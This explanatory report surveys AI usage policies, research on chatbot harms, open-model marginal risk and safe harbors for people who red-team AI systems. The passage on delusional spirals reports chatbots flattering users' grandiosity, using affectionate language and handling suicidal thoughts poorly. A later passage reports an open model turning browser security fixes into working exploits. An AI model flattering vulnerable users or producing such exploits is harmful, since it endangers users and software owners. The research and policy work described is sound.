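Only Character.AI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral named eating disorder content in their policies. Klyman warned that developers are less likely to train models to refuse content that few policies forbid, and that they lack the data to build filters for it. Amy Winecoff and Klyman addressed this gap in *From symptoms to systems*, published at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders, and sorted the risks these experts described into seven categories.

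Some of these risks would be hard to write into a list of forbidden uses. A chatbot might help someone hide her symptoms from her family, or give standard dieting advice that is harmless to most people but dangerous to her. Interviews can identify such risks but can't measure how often they occur. Other researchers have begun to test for them. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) uses the same seven categories to grade how harmful chatbots' answers are.

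Klyman had also suggested that researchers could ask users to donate their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which he co-wrote, catalogued the themes of messages in the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong, including one who died by suicide. The chatbots commonly encouraged users' belief in their own greatness and used affectionate language. Conversations that included talk of a personal bond tended to be much longer. The chatbots also responded poorly to suicidal and violent thoughts. Because the study looked at people who had already come to harm, it cannot show how common such spirals are.

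### Government rules, websites and datasets

Klyman and his colleagues have applied similar methods to other kinds of rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) combined companies' policies with regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and sorted the results into 314 types of risk, arranged in four levels from broad headings such as content safety down to specific risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) used these categories to build a test of whether a model will do what the written rules forbid. The AIR 2024 taxonomy has more than twice as many categories as Klyman's study of 30 companies, although it drew on the policies of nine. Government rules account for some of the difference, but the total also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks.

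Website owners write rules for AI developers too. Many use a file called robots.txt, which asks automated programs not to copy some or all of a site. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), a study with 49 authors including Klyman, traced these files and terms of service across 14,000 web domains. It focused on the sites behind several large training datasets, including C4, a public collection of web text. In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, website owners used robots.txt to put at least 5% of all the text in C4 off limits, including at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

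The gap between 5% and 45% exists partly because many sites forbid copying in their terms but not in robots.txt, so a crawler that checks only the file misses the restriction. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, which is only a request. No repeat of the audit had surfaced by December 2026, so its figures are more than two years old, and there is no comparable measure of how much of the web is off limits today.

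Restrictions can also get lost after someone copies material into a dataset. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit by a research collective, the Data Provenance Initiative, examined nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried limits on commercial use. A company could therefore comply with a dataset's licence and still train on material whose owners had restricted commercial use.

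There is much less evidence on how anyone enforces these rules. Klyman noted in 2024 that Google had reported taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Some companies now publish more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns, so Anthropic enforces at least some of its rules. But Anthropic chose which cases to describe, so the report doesn't show what share of people who break a rule lose their accounts.

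## Proposals on open models and protection for outside testers

Some people want governments to restrict the release of open models because open developers can rarely enforce their own rules. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined the argument that these models are unusually dangerous and concluded that nobody yet had enough evidence to say how much risk they added.

### What sets open models apart

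By their account, open models differ from closed ones in five ways. More people can get an open model, and users can customise it more thoroughly. Users can also run it on their own hardware, so a hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company. The developer cannot recall the model, and it cannot monitor its use, so scammers benefit from the same privacy as the hospital.

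Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with five benefits. More people get a say in how a model should behave, because anyone can retrain it to follow different rules. Companies can build products with their own confidential data. Scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas closed developers regularly retire theirs. Outsiders can inspect the model more closely. And small firms can compete without training their own model. Training Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million in computing at February 2024 prices.

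They qualify most of these claims. Open developers generally can't learn from users' conversations as closed developers do. Tracing a model's biases to their source requires training data, which most open developers don't release. Open models are also unlikely to make the AI chip market less concentrated.

### The test of marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test to measure the marginal risk of each type of misuse, meaning the risk that open models add to what closed models or older technology already make possible. One of their two worked examples is the use of AI to automatically find software flaws.

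| Step | Automated discovery of software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or governments look for flaws they can exploit |
| Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and one good flaw is enough for them |
| Assess existing defences | Defenders run similar tools first, build security in layers and pay people who report flaws |
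| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models |
| Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and invest in using them |

They judged the marginal risk low. A closed model might not have been much safer, because its developer would struggle to tell whether a criminal or a security engineer was using it to search for flaws.

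In their other example, the test did not favour open models. People had already used open models to make large numbers of fake sexual images of real people. Using the models took little expertise and some ran on a phone, so withdrawing them was no longer feasible. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and recommended cracking down on the images and on models built specifically to make them.

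They also applied it to seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, and found six incomplete. A study might show that a model can write a convincing scam email without checking whether the email would get past a spam filter. One of the seven found that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already online.

An incomplete study leaves the risk unknown rather than showing that it is low. Kapoor and colleagues said that the earlier studies were not necessarily flawed. They also acknowledged that their test is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risks with the benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

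### Advice to governments

Klyman and many of the same colleagues had already considered the policy implications in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which warned that some proposed laws would hurt open developers most, even if they treated all developers alike. One proposal would make developers liable for harm that other people cause with their models, and an open developer could not reduce that liability by banning a customer. In some cases, they suggested targeting later steps in how harm happens, which for scam emails might mean better spam filters. A 2024 article in *Science* with the same title repeated the warning about uneven effects.

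In March 2024, Stanford researchers and others responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing a report on open models for the president. In Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), they urged policymakers to support the benefits of open models while gathering more evidence on marginal risk.

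NTIA came to a similar view in its *Recommendations*, which found that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restricting model weights at that time, or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when a risk crossed one. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best within that period, before the open model is released.

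Klyman also co-wrote the *Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a guide to more than 250 tools and resources for people who build models. It covers tasks such as choosing data and testing for risks, and offers practical help to small developers without a safety team.

### Can a moving baseline hide the danger?

A serious objection to the marginal risk test is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each new model makes some kind of attack 5% more likely. Each release looks acceptable compared with the last one, but after ten releases the attack is 63% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risks, describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario.

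How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss, its 2025 open release, with existing models and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous. Critics in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* called this kind of baseline "a moving target". Once gpt-oss was released, it became part of the baseline for the next developer.

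Kapoor and colleagues only partly avoid this problem. Their second and third steps use a world without open models as the baseline, which excludes earlier open releases. But they also allow comparison with closed models, which keep improving. An open model could therefore pass mainly because closed models had already made the world more dangerous.

One reasonable reply is to set a limit on total risk in advance and hold every release to it. The other, which also appears in the 2025 safety report, is that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the marginal risk test but adds a periodic review of the cumulative trend. Some of its authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, so at least one company with an interest in releasing models accepts that judging each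 release separately is not enough.

### Does the 2024 judgement still hold?

Open models are about as far behind closed ones as they were two years ago, at least on one measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. The largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model as of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Other leading open models had launched up to six months behind.

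These figures depend heavily on the measure. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes a 2024 estimate from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that open models were about a year and a half behind. Comparing that estimate with Raschka's latest figure would suggest a dramatic narrowing that Raschka's own series doesn't show.

The models themselves have improved greatly, however, and this matters more for the worked example. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The researchers' test doesn't show that criminals are doing the same, but it is much stronger evidence of danger than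 Kapoor and colleagues had for this kind of misuse in 2024.

Their judgement that the marginal risk was low now looks out of date if open models are compared with older tools, but it is easier to defend if they are compared with closed models, which are further ahead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cybersecurity. Defenders who use the best closed models therefore get about half a year's head start, which partly preserves the assumption in the table's last row. But the Firefox result suggests that a head start helps less if fixes reach users slowly.

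Z.AI tried to give defenders more time. Tse and colleagues report that it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Few developers appear to be this careful. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released since the start of 2025. Only one met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluating open models, and most met none.

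The call for better evidence therefore holds up better now than the reassurance about software flaws. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. The US government may not make these comparisons soon, since its new voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. A lead time of three to seven months is also very short for a legislature that starts gathering evidence only when a new danger appears.

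### Why outside testers want protection

People can look for flaws in open models without risking a ban for asking a dangerous question. Longpre and colleagues found that this helped make Llama one of the two main subjects of outside testing, along with OpenAI's models. But hundreds of millions of people use closed systems, and a flaw in one can do harm immediately. In March 2024, Longpre, Klyman and their colleagues asked companies to promise not to punish people who test such systems responsibly.

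They first reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found evidence of a process for appealing suspensions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules. Several companies offered rewards or legal protection to people who reported security problems, such as a way into someone else's account, but these schemes mostly did not cover testers who got a chatbot to produce hate speech.

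They also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or whether the suspensions were justified. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without explanation, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

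The rest of the evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues. Some described researchers who delayed work, shared findings with only a few people or chose safer topics because they feared losing access. Longpre and colleagues call this an "imperfect sample" because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. That could make the problem look smaller than it is, but people who have had trouble with a company are also more likely to join a campaign for protection, which could make it look larger. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The evidence shows that the companies had the power to punish good research and sometimes used it, but not how much research was lost as a result.

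### Two promises

Under the *legal safe harbor*, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules. The promise would cover two US laws in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer system without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted material. The company would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The legal risk is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

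Longpre and colleagues also propose a *technical safe harbor*, because legal protection alone would not stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. The company would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. It could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or it could keep its usual enforcement but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

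In return, researchers would have to test only the systems that the company's rules cover, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A tester who came across someone's private data would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

Longpre and colleagues insist that a company must not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their existing policies. A company has an interest in deciding that an embarrassing study was done in bad faith, so researchers can't rely on its promise to protect good-faith research.

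Companies cannpromise testers immunity from prosecution, because the state decides whom to prosecute. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors. The US Department of Justice set a partial precedent in 2022 when it announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers.

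### Could bad actors claim to be researchers?

A fraudster caught using a chatbot to write scam emails could say that he was testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection for outside testers depends on what a person did, judged afterwards. Someone who sent the emails to victims has broken the rules and gets no protection, so the company can still sue him.

That answer works well for the legal safe harbor but less well for the technical one, because a company may have to decide whether to close an account before it knows what the user will do with the model's output. The appeal route mostly solves this problem. The company can still suspend a suspicious account at once, and the fraudster gains only if he also deceives the reviewers. The main drawback is that hearing appeals takes staff time.

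Judging testers' conduct afterwards gives little protection if a single answer could help someone cause mass casualties. Approval in advance seems better for that kind of testing but, as Longpre and colleagues recognise, a company's critics may never get access if it chooses only a few friendly partners.

### Who has adopted the idea

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", which is the clearest sign that the proposal influenced a company. However, Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities OpenAI would protect.

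Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 to cover research on generative AI, but in October 2024 the office declined to recommend one. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came more from companies' control over their own platforms than from section 1201. If that is right, an exemption would have helped little, and promises from the companies matter more.

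The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a version of both promises. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their most capable models and meet certain conditions. But this protects evaluators the developer has given access to, so it may do little for someone who finds a flaw through an ordinary account.

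In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work. This closely resembles the legal safe harbor proposed in 2024, but HackerOne did not mention account suspensions in its announcement or explain who would settle disputes about good faith. It listed Anthropic as a customer but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the standard.

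### Getting reports to the right people

Protecting testers does not ensure that their findings reach everyone who needs them. A flaw in one chatbot often exists in similar systems, but researchers frequently tell only one company or nobody. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* announced a proposal by 34 authors, including Klyman, for a shared reporting system.

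A tester would fill in a standard form describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs. Companies would pay bounties for a wider range of flaws than the security problems they usually reward. A new coordination centre would pass each report to the affected developers, hosting services and app makers, and decide how long to keep sensitive details from the public. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which both sell reporting services, were among the 24 organisations whose staff helped write the proposal.

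Open models would be the hardest case for such a centre, because a developer that publishes a corrected model can't make people replace the copies they already have.
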